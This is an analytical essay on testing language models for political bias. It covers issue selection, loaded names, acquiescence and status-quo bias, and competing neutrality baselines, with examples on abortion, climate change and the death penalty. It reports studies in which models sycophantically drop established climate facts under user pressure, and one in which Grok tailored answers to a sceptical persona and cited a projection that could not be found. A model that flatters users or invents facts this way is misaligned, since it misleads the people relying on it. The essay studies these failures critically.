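A tester can call an issue contested because the public is split, because the parties' voters differ, or because experts disagree. An issue can meet one criterion but not another. If half of each party's voters want to ban abortion after 15 weeks, the public is evenly split but the parties' voters do not differ. Gallup's May 2026 poll on same-sex marriage, by contrast, shows a 50-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

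Whether abortion splits the public depends on the proposition. Few respondents to the 2020 election survey thought the law should never permit abortion, so a total ban divides people much less evenly than a limit at some stage of pregnancy might. The median voter scored 0.26 on abortion in the 2022 survey and 0.17 in 2024, much closer to strong Democrats than to strong Republicans. Experts can settle only parts of the dispute. Doctors can say when a fetus can survive outside the womb, but their expertise doesn't settle whether the law should protect it from then on.

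Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing global warming, but many more Republicans than Democrats doubt it. A tester who looks for issues that divide the parties will include a question about the cause of warming, while one who looks for issues that divide experts will leave it out. If the question is included, a model that answers it accurately will seem to side with the Democrats.

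The abstract of *EcoEval*, a set of tests on climate change, describes scoring factual answers for correctness and policy answers for balance. Scoring both kinds of answer together can reward bad answers. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established climate facts. On a single left–right scale, a model that gave in to a sceptic would appear to become more moderate.

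Climate policy comes closer to meeting all three criteria. Economists can estimate how far a carbon tax would cut emissions and who would pay for it, but they disagree about some of the estimates, and no estimate can settle how much people today should give up for later generations. The median voter scored 0.14 on the survey's climate questions in 2022 and 0.33 in 2024. Both scores are again nearer to the strong Democrats, but the scale puts strong Democrats at 0 and strong Republicans at 1 on every issue, so it can't show whether the parties are further apart on climate than on abortion.

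The criterion for choosing questions can change a test's headline result. When a critic of the Washington Post's test dropped the questions where one side's position was fringe, the share of GPT-5.5's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell by more than half.

### Names that favour a side

Once a tester has chosen an issue, it needs a name. Three names for the abortion dispute show how much a name can take for granted:

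| Name in the request | What it takes for granted | What a favourable text would support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Reproductive rights" | The choice is a right | Legal abortion, and perhaps contraception or fertility treatment |
| "Abortion" | Nothing about the law | Unclear, since the text could defend legality, easier access or the procedure itself |
| "Protecting unborn life" | The fetus has a life that others should protect | Restrictions on abortion, or better care during pregnancy |

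A model that writes favourably about whatever a request names would appear to support legal abortion when asked about "reproductive rights" and to oppose it when asked about "protecting unborn life". A tester can detect this by sending requests that differ only in the name. If the stance reverses, the test has measured the effect of the name. "Abortion" is the fairest of the three terms, but it needs to be part of a proposition, such as "Abortion should be legal up to 15 weeks."

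The names for climate issues differ in what they refer to as well as in tone. "Climate change" is a phenomenon, "reducing carbon emissions" is a goal, and "a carbon tax" is one way to pursue it. Someone can accept the science and want lower emissions but oppose the tax because they prefer nuclear power or think the tax would hurt poor households. The second objection is common on the left, so even a clear "no" to a carbon tax doesn't show that a model is conservative. A model's favourable essay on reducing emissions is even weaker evidence of its view of the tax.

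### Which way a proposition points

Even when an issue is named fairly, the result can mislead if the model tends to agree with whatever it reads. Osman and colleagues found that the Israeli model DictaLM never consistently opposed a post from any of the political blocs, and that EuroLLM supported more of each bloc's posts than it opposed. They attribute this to a general tendency to agree. Such a model would look left-wing if most of the propositions in a test came from the left.

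Testers can correct for this by asking about each proposition and its reverse. Let A₁ be the share of responses that agree with "The government should tax carbon emissions", and A₂ the share that agree with "The government should not tax carbon emissions". The corrected level of support is:

support = (A₁ + 1 − A₂) / 2

Suppose a model agrees with the positive version of a statement 80% of the time (A₁) and with the negative version 50% of the time (A₂). A consistent model's two shares would add up to 100%, so the extra 30 points come from agreement with both versions. The corrected support is 65%, but a tester who used only the positive version would report 80%, and one who used only the negative version would report 50%. The formula assumes that the tendency to agree is equally strong for both versions.

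Some models err towards answering "no" instead of towards agreement. Cheung, Maier and Lieder studied how models handle moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models leaned towards "no" even where the logically equivalent question called for "yes", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. They were also more likely than people to recommend doing nothing. Testers therefore can't assume that a model always errs towards agreement, and have to measure its errors in the question format they use.

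### Existing policies and new ones

Whether a policy already exists can affect a chatbot's answer even more. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada asked chatbots about the same policies both as new plans and as existing ones. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives an example in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot said no, but when the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot said to keep it.

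The team wrote 24 such scenarios on animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps and presented each version once as a new policy and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. Another model sorted the 28,800 responses, and one of the researchers checked a sample. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy was presented as existing and about 34% when it was presented as new.

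Those two figures average 52%, so the chatbots were almost evenly divided overall. A tester would find a clear majority in favour if they described every policy as existing, and a clear majority against if they described every policy as new.

The researchers also report that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. The odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no":

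(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.34 / 0.66) ≈ 4.5

The higher figure probably comes from comparing answers within each scenario, which tends to produce larger odds ratios than pooling all the answers. The effect is large by either figure, and it was similar across chatbots. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models showed the same pattern.

Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repealing a law has costs that never passing it would not have, and people may have made plans around the law. The chatbots showed no strong sign of favouring the familiar option in their advice on recipes and home heating, so the 36-point gap is good evidence about policy questions but not about every kind of advice.

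The preference for the status quo has no fixed political direction. If it extends to abortion, which the study did not cover, a model would tend to defend a ban in Texas, where one is in force, and legal abortion in California. Similarly, a question about a carbon tax would be about keeping one in Sweden but introducing one at the federal level in the United States. A model may also infer what already exists from where the user lives. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were from Norway, where such cars are common, than to users from Canada.

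This can also distort comparisons with parties. The models in Barmettler's Swiss study may have looked centrist because they rejected most proposals. They could have looked quite different if the propositions had been to keep existing laws.

### Adding the issues up

The issues in a test affect its total most when a model's positions vary. The table uses Aldahoul and colleagues' scores from the 2022 survey, where 0 is again the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. The averages are simple means of the issue scores:

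| Issue | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | Median voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.39 |
| Climate | 0.37 | −0.26 | 0.14 |
| Government spending | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.25 |
| Executive orders | 0.11 | −0.15 | 0.17 |
| Average of the four issues above | 0.01 | −0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gun control | 1.05 | −0.02 | 0.33 |
| Immigration | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Abortion | 0.70 | −0.34 | 0.26 |
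| Police | 0.44 | −0.52 | 0.43 |
| Average of gun control, immigration, abortion and police | 0.67 | −0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average of all eight issues | 0.34 | −0.22 | 0.30 |

A test of healthcare, climate, spending and executive orders would place Claude level with the average strong Democrat. A test of gun control, immigration, abortion and police would place it closer to the strong Republicans, and a test of all eight issues would place it near the median voter. None of these averages is wrong, and all draw on the same set of answers. But each gives its issues equal weight and treats the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans as equally important on every issue. A voter who cares mainly about abortion would not accept that weighting.

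The issue scores also only partly support Aldahoul and colleagues' conclusion that the models' averages are moderate because strongly partisan positions offset one another. Across all models and issues, about half of the scores were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. So a strongly liberal position on healthcare or spending was usually offset by a more moderate position on another issue. Claude's score of 1.05 on gun control is unusual.

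There is a limit to how far a tester can shift a model's result by choosing issues. GPT-4o, for example, scored no higher than 0.00 on any of the eight issues, so no selection of them could move its average to the right of the strong Democrats.

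## What could count as a neutral answer

Röttger and colleagues included "the ethics of the death penalty" among their issues. The largest models from six families scored between −0.51 and −0.47 on it, where −1 means that every text opposes the death penalty and 1 that every text favours it. Democratic voters scored −0.04. Whether the models were biased depends on the neutral baseline, and testers have at least seven to choose from:

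| Baseline | A model is neutral on an issue if |
| --- | --- |
| Declining to answer | It gives no opinion and no arguments |
| Equal space | Each text gives both sides the same amount of room |
| Average voter | Its net support equals that of the public |
| Midpoint between parties | Its net support is halfway between those of the two main parties' voters |
| Expert consensus | It states what the relevant experts agree on, and reports their disagreement where they don't |
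| Mirrored requests | It does equally good work for whichever side the user asks it to support |
| Perceived slant | Readers, on average, don't think its texts favour a side |

### What a score of −0.49 can contain

Balanced texts count as zero, so different mixtures of texts can produce the same score. Take −0.49, the middle of the models' range, and let p be the share of texts in favour of the death penalty. The share against is then p + 0.49. If there are no refusals, the balanced share is:

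1 − p − (p + 0.49) = 0.51 − 2p

If no texts were in favour, 49% were against and 51% were balanced. If 20% were in favour, 69% were against and 11% were balanced.

To compare the baselines, suppose a model writes 100 texts about the ethics of the death penalty, of which 49 oppose it, 51 are balanced and none support it. When a user asks for one side, the model argues equally well for either. The model's default is neutral under IssueBench's majority rule because more than half of its texts are balanced, but under IssueBench's comparison with voters, the model is much more opposed to the death penalty than Democrats are.

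### Refusals and equal space

A model that declines to answer can't persuade anyone with its arguments, and users can easily see that it has declined. But refusals can do harm. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a minority group that can't find out what its rights are. A refusal could also keep a prisoner's family from learning how appeals against a death sentence work. A model can also be biased if it refuses requests from only one side.

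Giving each side equal space shows readers arguments that a one-sided text would leave out, and testers can check it by counting words. It works less well when people hold more than two positions. On iSideWith, the voting advice application that supplied IssueBench's voter data, 57% of American users chose a plain "yes" to the death penalty and 26% a plain "no". Another 13% would allow it only for "horrific crimes with undeniable evidence". An essay split equally between keeping and abolishing the death penalty could easily omit that position.

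### Voters and parties

Testers have long used the average voter's views as a baseline. OpinionQA, an early test described in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, compared nine models' answers with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups. This baseline appeals because it comes from the public rather than from the tester's own idea of the centre.

However, a model can match public opinion without writing a single balanced text. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 66% of Americans favour the death penalty and 32% oppose it, a net support of +0.34. A model that argued for the death penalty in two-thirds of its essays and against it in one-third would nearly match that figure, but the reader of any one essay would get only one side.

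The public's position also depends on the poll. Gallup found only 52% in favour in October 2025, according to *USA*, by the Italian campaign group Nessuno tocchi Caino. If everyone else was opposed, net support was +0.04. Gallup interviewed people by telephone, whereas Pew's panel is mostly online. When Pew ran both kinds of survey at almost the same time in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points higher online. Much of the gap between Gallup and Pew could therefore come from the survey method.

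IssueBench's prompt asked about "the ethics of the death penalty", so a poll about morality may be a closer match. In June 2026, Gallup found that 52% of Americans considered the death penalty morally acceptable and 39% did not, according to Hands Off Cain's *USA*. That is a difference of +0.13. Pew's figures for a similar question, 68% and 28%, give +0.40.

A tester who worries about favouritism between parties may prefer the midpoint between them, because it gives both equal weight even if one has more voters. In Pew's survey, Republicans favoured the death penalty by 84% to 15% (+0.69) and Democrats by 51% to 48% (+0.03), so the midpoint is +0.36.

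The midpoint between the parties can shift even when opinion in one party barely changes. *Facts About the Death Penalty* (Anderson, 2025) reports Gallup figures in which Republican support for the death penalty went from 80% in 2000 to 81% in 2025, while Democratic support fell from 56% to 32%. The midpoint therefore fell from 68% to 56.5%. A model that supported the death penalty in 62% of its texts in both years would have been on the liberal side of the midpoint in 2000 and on the conservative side in 2025.

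The choice of poll also affects how far the models appear to be from Democrats. A model at −0.49 is 0.45 to the left of IssueBench's figure for Democrats. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 68% of Democrats did not favour the death penalty. If all of them opposed it, the score for Democrats was −0.36, and the model is only 0.13 to the left of that.

### Experts, mirrored requests and readers

Scoring answers against expert consensus keeps a test from treating popular mistakes as neutral, but experts on crime have no special authority on whether the state may execute a murderer.

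Whether executions deter murder is a factual question, though a hard one. RealClearWire's *AI's Left-Wing Bias on Crime and Gun Control* (2024) describes a test in which 20 chatbots answered 16 questions, including "Does the death penalty deter crime?", and their answers were rated as liberal or conservative. If the evidence clearly showed no deterrent effect, an accurate answer would be rated liberal.

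An answer on deterrence would not settle the policy question either. In Pew's survey, 66% of Americans favoured the death penalty but only 39% said it deterred serious crime. So at least 27% favoured it without saying it was a deterrent, presumably because they think murderers deserve it or that executing them prevents them from killing again.

With mirrored requests, testers don't need to know where the political centre is. But a model could pass by writing two equally useless essays. The invented model also passes, because mirrored requests can't detect its default stance.

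Readers' ratings can reveal missing arguments that a word count would not detect, as in the Alibaba answer that seemed left-leaning. Harrison reports that the Google answer readers saw as neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was "no widespread consensus".

As with climate science, any accurate statement about whether race affects death sentences would probably seem slanted to many people in one of the parties. Pew found that 77% of Republicans but 23% of Democrats say that Black and White people are equally likely to receive a death sentence for similar crimes. A model could avoid seeming slanted by never mentioning race, but it would leave out an argument that matters to many opponents of the death penalty. Andrew Hall, who helped to develop the reader ratings, calls neutrality "not a panacea" and thinks that some matters of fact or principle may need to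 outweigh perceptions of slant.

### The same texts by all seven baselines

The table applies the baselines to the invented model, whose score of −0.49 is typical of the real models. The Gallup figures are calculated as if everyone who did not favour the death penalty opposed it.

| Baseline | Neutral point | Result for the 100 texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declining to answer | No answer | Not neutral, because even the balanced texts answer |
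| Equal space | Half of each text for each side | 51 texts neutral, 49 biased against the death penalty |
| Average voter | +0.04 (Gallup) or +0.34 (Pew) | Biased against, by 0.53 or 0.83 |
| Midpoint between parties | +0.13 (Gallup) or +0.36 (Pew) | Biased against, by 0.62 or 0.85 |
| Expert consensus | None on the ethics | No result, except on factual claims |
| Mirrored requests | Equally good essays | Neutral |
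| Perceived slant | Average rating of zero | Probably mildly left-leaning |

The last result is a guess. It assumes that readers would rate the 49 opposing texts like the Alibaba answer and the 51 balanced texts like the Google answer. The average would then be to the left of zero, but closer to zero than the average for the opposing texts alone.

A headline writer could accurately call this model either "biased" or "neutral", depending on the baseline. Readers would learn little from either label unless the headline also included that baseline.

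### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be fully neutral, by which they mean favouring no political viewpoint over another. They give both philosophical and technical reasons.

Nobody can discuss a political topic without taking some kind of position. Even a commitment to neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility. But a model can still be neutral between the sides of a particular issue, just as a football referee who insists on the rules can be neutral between the teams. Presenting both sides of the death penalty debate assumes that both deserve a hearing. Someone who thinks executions are too evil to debate will reject that assumption, but the model's answer may still favour neither keeping nor abolishing them.

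Fisher and colleagues partly accept this reply. They say that "neutrality of justification", the principle that political rules should not rest on the claim that one way of life is better than another, may be possible for people who accept the values behind it.

They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are political positions too. This is a strong objection to the average-voter and midpoint baselines. For example, allowing executions only for the worst murders is a moderate position that both abolitionists and keen supporters of the death penalty would reject. The objection is much weaker against a text that explains the arguments for both sides and recommends nothing, because such a text doesn't take the moderate position either. The writer could still introduce bias when choosing which arguments to include.

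A further argument is that nobody can tell whether an attempt at neutrality has succeeded, because its consequences are uncertain and outsiders can't see the intentions behind it. Philosophers have long distinguished neutrality of effect, which depends on consequences, from neutrality of aim, which depends on intentions. John Rawls, whose definition Fisher and colleagues quote, thought a state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive view of life over another. He defended this neutrality of aim but considered neutrality of effect impossible in practice, since almost any law will help some ways of life attract more followers than others.

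Verification is less of a problem for language models than this argument suggests. Testers can examine the text itself without knowing what the developer intended, although the US government's definition depends partly on intent. Researchers can also estimate the text's consequences with experiments. Aldahoul and colleagues decided beforehand on the smallest effect on people's views that would matter, and they could rule out an effect that large for models that chatted without instructions to argue a side. Even if nobody could verify that a model was neutral, that would not make neutrality impossible.

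The training data and human ratings used to build models contain political leans, which make neutrality hard to achieve, but developers can measure and reduce them. A model's answers also vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give one-sided answers. This rules out neutrality only if every answer has to be neutral. Users who read only one answer may care more about it than about the average, so testers should report both the average and the share of one-sided answers.

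Fisher and colleagues' experiment suggests that models can come fairly close to balance on some tasks. They gave 3,000 political opinion prompts to each of four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4o presented several reasonable viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while R1 took a side in about 21%. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own, and a small human check found only 75% agreement, so the 99.3% is probably less precise than it looks. Mentioning several viewpoints is also a lower standard than treating them equally. On IssueBench's writing tasks, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, wrote much more one-sided texts about the death penalty.

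Together, these arguments show that no model can affect every side equally or start from a point that everyone accepts as the centre, but a model may still be able to treat two stated sides alike.

### Whether balance favours the stronger side

Finally, Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. They give the example of an international conflict, in which a neutral stance often benefits the more powerful country. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the article on the Washington Post's test, reports a similar view among scholars. By this reasoning, Gemini's habit of presenting both sides is itself political. Hall also acknowledges that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo.

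A country that stays out of a war can decide the outcome by withholding weapons or aid. A balanced essay could also help the stronger side, though less directly. If its arguments cancel out and readers keep their opinions, the law will probably stay as it is. An essay on the death penalty would then help to keep it in the parts of the United States where it is in force, and to keep it illegal in the 97 countries that iSideWith lists as having outlawed it. Like the chatbots' own preference for existing policies, this effect has no fixed political direction.

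But "stronger" can also mean "more popular", and then equal space helps the weaker side. In Pew's survey, 32% of Americans oppose the death penalty, but their view would get half of an essay that gave both sides equal space. Supporters of the death penalty could reasonably complain that this makes abolition look more popular than it is.

The objection is most convincing to people who judge neutrality by its effects. Someone who judges it by equal treatment can reply that an honest vote count isn't biased just because the more popular candidate wins. That reply won't satisfy people who think a model should protect those with little power, but they are asking for something other than neutrality. Ceren Budak, a digital platforms researcher, told the Post that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about" and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups.

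### Eight approximations

Because they think full neutrality is impossible, Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, some to a model's behaviour as a whole, and one to all the models on the market:

| Applies to | Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines | Users may not get information they need |
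| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | Stating the current policy can look like endorsing it |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer may still influence people |
| One model | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | It may give everyone the same biased answer |
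| One model | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | Users see fewer opposing views |
| One model | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leans | The leans remain |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose between models with different leans | Contradictory answers may confuse users |

Uniform neutrality requires a model to give a conservative and a liberal the same answer about the death penalty, while reflective neutrality requires different answers. Törnberg and Schimmel treat tailoring answers in this way as sycophancy. But Schaul reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that personalisation was the solution because "neutral" means different things to different people.

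Some of the formal definitions are also too loose. Fisher and colleagues define avoidance as:

dist(M(x), y*) > k

Here M(x) is the model's answer to the question x, y* is the answer the user would prefer, and k is a minimum distance in meaning. Both a bland fact about the death penalty and a passionate essay against the user's position would satisfy this condition.

Their definition of neutrality through diversity has a similar problem. It requires the variance of the models' answers to be above some threshold. On a scale where negative numbers are left-wing, three models with stances of −1, −0.5 and 0 have a variance of 0.17, although none of them leans right. Three models at −0.4, 0 and 0.4 are spread evenly around the centre but have a variance of only 0.11. A better definition would also require models on both sides of the centre.

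Testers must also decide which questions call for balance. Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers about the rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so they counted it as a fault that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 69% of those questions. The declaration includes a right to life, and many opponents of the death penalty say that executions violate it. Whether a balanced answer about the death penalty counts as a fault or a success therefore depends on whether the tester classes the topic as human rights or political opinion. The Decoder raises a related objection to the Post's test, arguing that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with universal human rights and that presenting them as equal would relativise those rights.

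Fisher and colleagues also suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings on different kinds of issues and the likely sources of those leanings, such as the training data. It would let users see several baselines at once, though someone would still have to choose the baselines.

### Ranking answers by an ideal that none can reach

Neutrality can be a useful standard even if no answer is fully neutral, because some answers are more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues make this point by quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

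To rank answers by how close they come to neutrality, however, testers need to agree on the direction of improvement. The table shows four invented essays on the death penalty. Each score is the share of the essay that supports the death penalty minus the share that opposes it:

| Share of the essay in favour | Score | Distance from equal space | Distance from Pew's voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
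| 0% | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 10% | −0.80 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 67% | +0.34 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Under both baselines, the essay with nothing in favour ranks last and the one with 10% in favour ranks next to last. Only the order of the other two depends on the baseline. A developer could therefore improve the most one-sided essays without first deciding what perfect neutrality means.

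The same is true of the models in IssueBench. Their scores are around −0.49, while the US averages and the party midpoints are above zero. Raising the scores to zero would bring the models closer to equal space, the average voter and the party midpoint. Raising them past zero would move the models away from equal space but still closer to the other two.

### Countries with different political centres

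The average voter and the midpoint between parties both vary from country to country. If 75% of a country's voters opposed the death penalty and 25% supported it, their net support would be −0.50. Measured against that country's average voter, the models in IssueBench would be almost exactly neutral, although the same texts put them far to the left of the American public.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) builds a separate benchmark for each of three countries. It compares models' votes on parliamentary motions with those of real parties, using 2,701 motions and 15 parties in the Netherlands, 10,584 motions and nine parties in Norway, and 2,480 motions and ten parties in Spain. This shows where a model stands within each country's politics, but it doesn't produce a single neutral point for all three. Parties also sometimes vote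 tactically, so a vote against a motion doesn't always mean a party opposes the policy.

Other baselines are easier to use across countries. Testers anywhere can compare responses to mirrored requests or check whether each side gets equal space, and expert consensus on a factual question shouldn't vary between countries. But testers still need local knowledge to choose the issues and sides. Giving equal space to arguments for keeping and abolishing the death penalty suits the United States. In a country that abolished it decades ago and where hardly anyone wants it back, the same split may seem as odd as Gemini's argument for conquering territory.

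A developer could adapt its model's answers to each user's country, but giving different answers to the same question conflicts with uniform neutrality. The model would also have to infer where the user lives, and language is a poor guide. A Spanish speaker may live in Spain, which has no death penalty, or in Texas, which does. Fisher and colleagues suggest separate nutrition labels for different countries and languages. These labels would let a developer keep one default answer and still show users how it compares with opinion where they live.

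## Why results differ between abortion and climate change

Tests tend to find a clearer lean on climate change than on abortion. On abortion, models are divided, balanced or mildly supportive of access, while on climate change they more often support action. In the headline study, five models favoured reproductive rights and five opposed them. On IssueBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote balanced texts about "the ethics of abortion" but favourable ones about reducing carbon emissions. There are exceptions, such as GPT-4o's answers to the 2022 US voter survey, which were slightly more liberal on abortion than on climate, relative to the two parties' strong supporters.

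Part of the difference comes from which questions the tests include. Each issue involves factual, moral and policy questions, and a model can reasonably treat each kind differently.

### Factual, moral and policy questions

| Kind of question | Climate change | Abortion | What experts can settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | Are people causing global warming? | How safe is an abortion for the woman? | Most of it |
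| Moral | How much do we owe people who will live in 100 years? | What moral status does a fetus have? | Nothing, beyond the relevant facts |
| Policy | Should the government tax carbon or subsidise nuclear plants? | Until what stage, if any, should abortion be legal? | The likely effects of each option |

Experts strongly agree on both factual questions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2018 that legal abortion in the United States is safe and effective. Many opponents of abortion would object on moral grounds that it isn't safe for the fetus, but this doesn't dispute the medical data.

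Policy questions mix facts with values, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. To decide how high a carbon tax should be, economists have to convert future harm into today's money, using a discount rate r:

value today = harm / (1 + r)^years

A harm of $1,000 in 100 years counts as about $370 today at a discount rate of 1%, and about $20 at 4%. Two economists who agree completely about the climate could therefore disagree by a factor of almost 19 about how much to spend on preventing that harm. The rate they choose depends partly on how fast they expect the economy to grow and partly on whether they think a later generation's welfare should count for less.

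The mix of questions can make a model's results differ between the two issues even if the model treats both the same way. Suppose a model answers factual questions accurately and presents both sides on all other questions. A tester asks it ten questions about each issue and counts an accurate answer on warming or medical safety as liberal. If six of the climate questions are factual but only one of the abortion questions is, the model gives liberal answers 60% of the time on climate and 10% of the time on abortion.

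Some real tests ask different kinds of questions about the two issues. Peng and colleagues' abortion questions were about the law and who should decide, but neither of their two climate questions was about policy.

### False balance and the opposite error

False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one of them. In the classic study, *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains all of it. The reporters were following a normal rule of journalism, but readers got a poor idea of what climate scientists thought.

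The opposite error is to present a political choice as if science had settled it. Whether a balanced answer is good therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Equal weight to both sides | All the weight on one side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are people causing global warming? | False balance | Accurate, if it's the side with the evidence |
| Should the government tax carbon? | Fair | Treats a political choice as settled |

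Chatbots produce false balance on subjects that have little to do with party politics. For an audit, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots in February 2025 about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated nearly half of the answers problematic (HealthDay, 2026). The chatbots often presented scientifically supported and unsupported claims as equally credible, according to Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026).

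The best-known example on climate change is Grok 3. In 2025, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked it whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok's answer cited US government findings on the risks, then contrasted them with claims from people who downplay those risks. Its reply to a reporter included the line "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water". Earlier versions of Grok had not done this, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave the scientific consensus.

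Dessler speculated that xAI had programmed Grok to give a "both sides" response, according to *What We're Up Against*, an article by NCSE, a US group that defends science teaching. Grok gave a similar explanation when a reporter asked, but a chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, and xAI did not comment.

Some of what Grok wrote was legitimate balance, though. One passage cited Bjørn Lomborg's argument that adapting to warming is cheaper than drastic cuts in emissions. This is a policy argument that someone who accepts the science can make, although many economists would dispute it.

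ChatGPT's answer to the same question makes a mild form of the opposite error by moving from fact to policy. It called climate change an urgent threat, then added that "urgent action is required to mitigate emissions". Scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, but whether action is "required" also depends on how much warming people are willing to accept and what they would give up to avoid it. The question's wording makes this error more likely, because "urgent" is partly a judgment about priorities.

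### Users who doubt climate science

During COP30, the UN climate conference in November 2025, the campaign group Global Witness tested how chatbots adapt to a sceptical user. Its report, *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), describes two invented users who each put seven questions to Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI. One liked scientists and trusted mainstream media, while the other disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 wasn't real and trusted online influencers. Neither mentioned any beliefs about the climate.

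Meta AI gave the two users much the same information. ChatGPT suggested some climate sceptics to the second user, but only after stating the scientific consensus, and with warnings about their reliability. Grok's answers differed the most between the two users. It recommended climate scientists and journalists to the first user and "a solid line-up of climate truth-tellers" to the second, including people whom a fact-checking organisation lists as spreading climate misinformation. It also told the second user that a UN agency had projected a 15% calorie shortfall by 2030 under net-zero policies, but Global Witness could find no such projection.

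The group doesn't report repeating the conversations, so small differences could be due to chance. Grok's change is less likely to be due to chance, because it appeared in answers to several of the questions.

However, Global Witness sometimes treats policy positions as misinformation. It criticised Grok for suggesting a post in favour of funding carbon capture, arguing that disinformation campaigns promote such solutions. People can accept all of climate science and still want to fund carbon capture. An earlier investigation, *Greenwashing and bothsidesism in AI chatbot answers about fossil fuels' role*, faulted chatbots for not adequately reflecting fossil fuel companies' "complicity" in the climate crisis. The amount of carbon that came from a company's products is a fact, but the company's complicity is a moral judgment. A tester who scores that judgment as a fact will mark a fair answer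 as inaccurate.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* provides a more controlled test of how a model adapts. It sent GPT 5.4 mini requests for information and opinions that leaned towards climate urgency, away from it or neither way. The table shows the average lean of the responses, from −2 (all urgency) to 2 (all against urgency):

| Request | User's lean | IssueBench-style templates | Requests written by Claude |
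| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | None | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Information | Towards urgency | −1.63 | −0.78 |
| Information | Away from urgency | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Opinion | None | −1.03 | −0.30 |
| Opinion | Towards urgency | −1.16 | −1.04 |
| Opinion | Away from urgency | −0.79 | −0.14 |

With Claude's more realistic requests, the model mostly agreed with users who stressed the urgency of climate change and gave nearly balanced responses to those who played it down. It adapted to both groups but didn't take the sceptical side.

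As with writing requests, the neutral templates produced a much stronger lean than Claude's neutral requests, mainly because of the phrase inserted into them. The size of the gap depended on the topic. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total gap across the study's six topics, and there was almost no gap on the adoption of AI. The study did not cover abortion.

A chatbot that holds to the consensus may also change a sceptic's mind. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) cites two experiments in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's doubts about climate change.

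### Climate policy and nuclear energy

A model's support for climate action in general is weak evidence of which policies it recommends. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, David Rozado asked 24 models for policy recommendations for the European Union, collecting 30 from each model on each of 20 topics. GPT-4o mini classified more than 80% of the recommendations as containing left-leaning proposals.

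Rozado also listed the terms that chatbots used most often. On energy, these included "renewable energy", "energy efficiency" and "greenhouse gas" but not "nuclear energy", which was on the list for a model that Rozado had trained to be right-wing. The chatbots also often brought up "climate change" in recommendations on other topics, including agriculture, international relations and cultural heritage.

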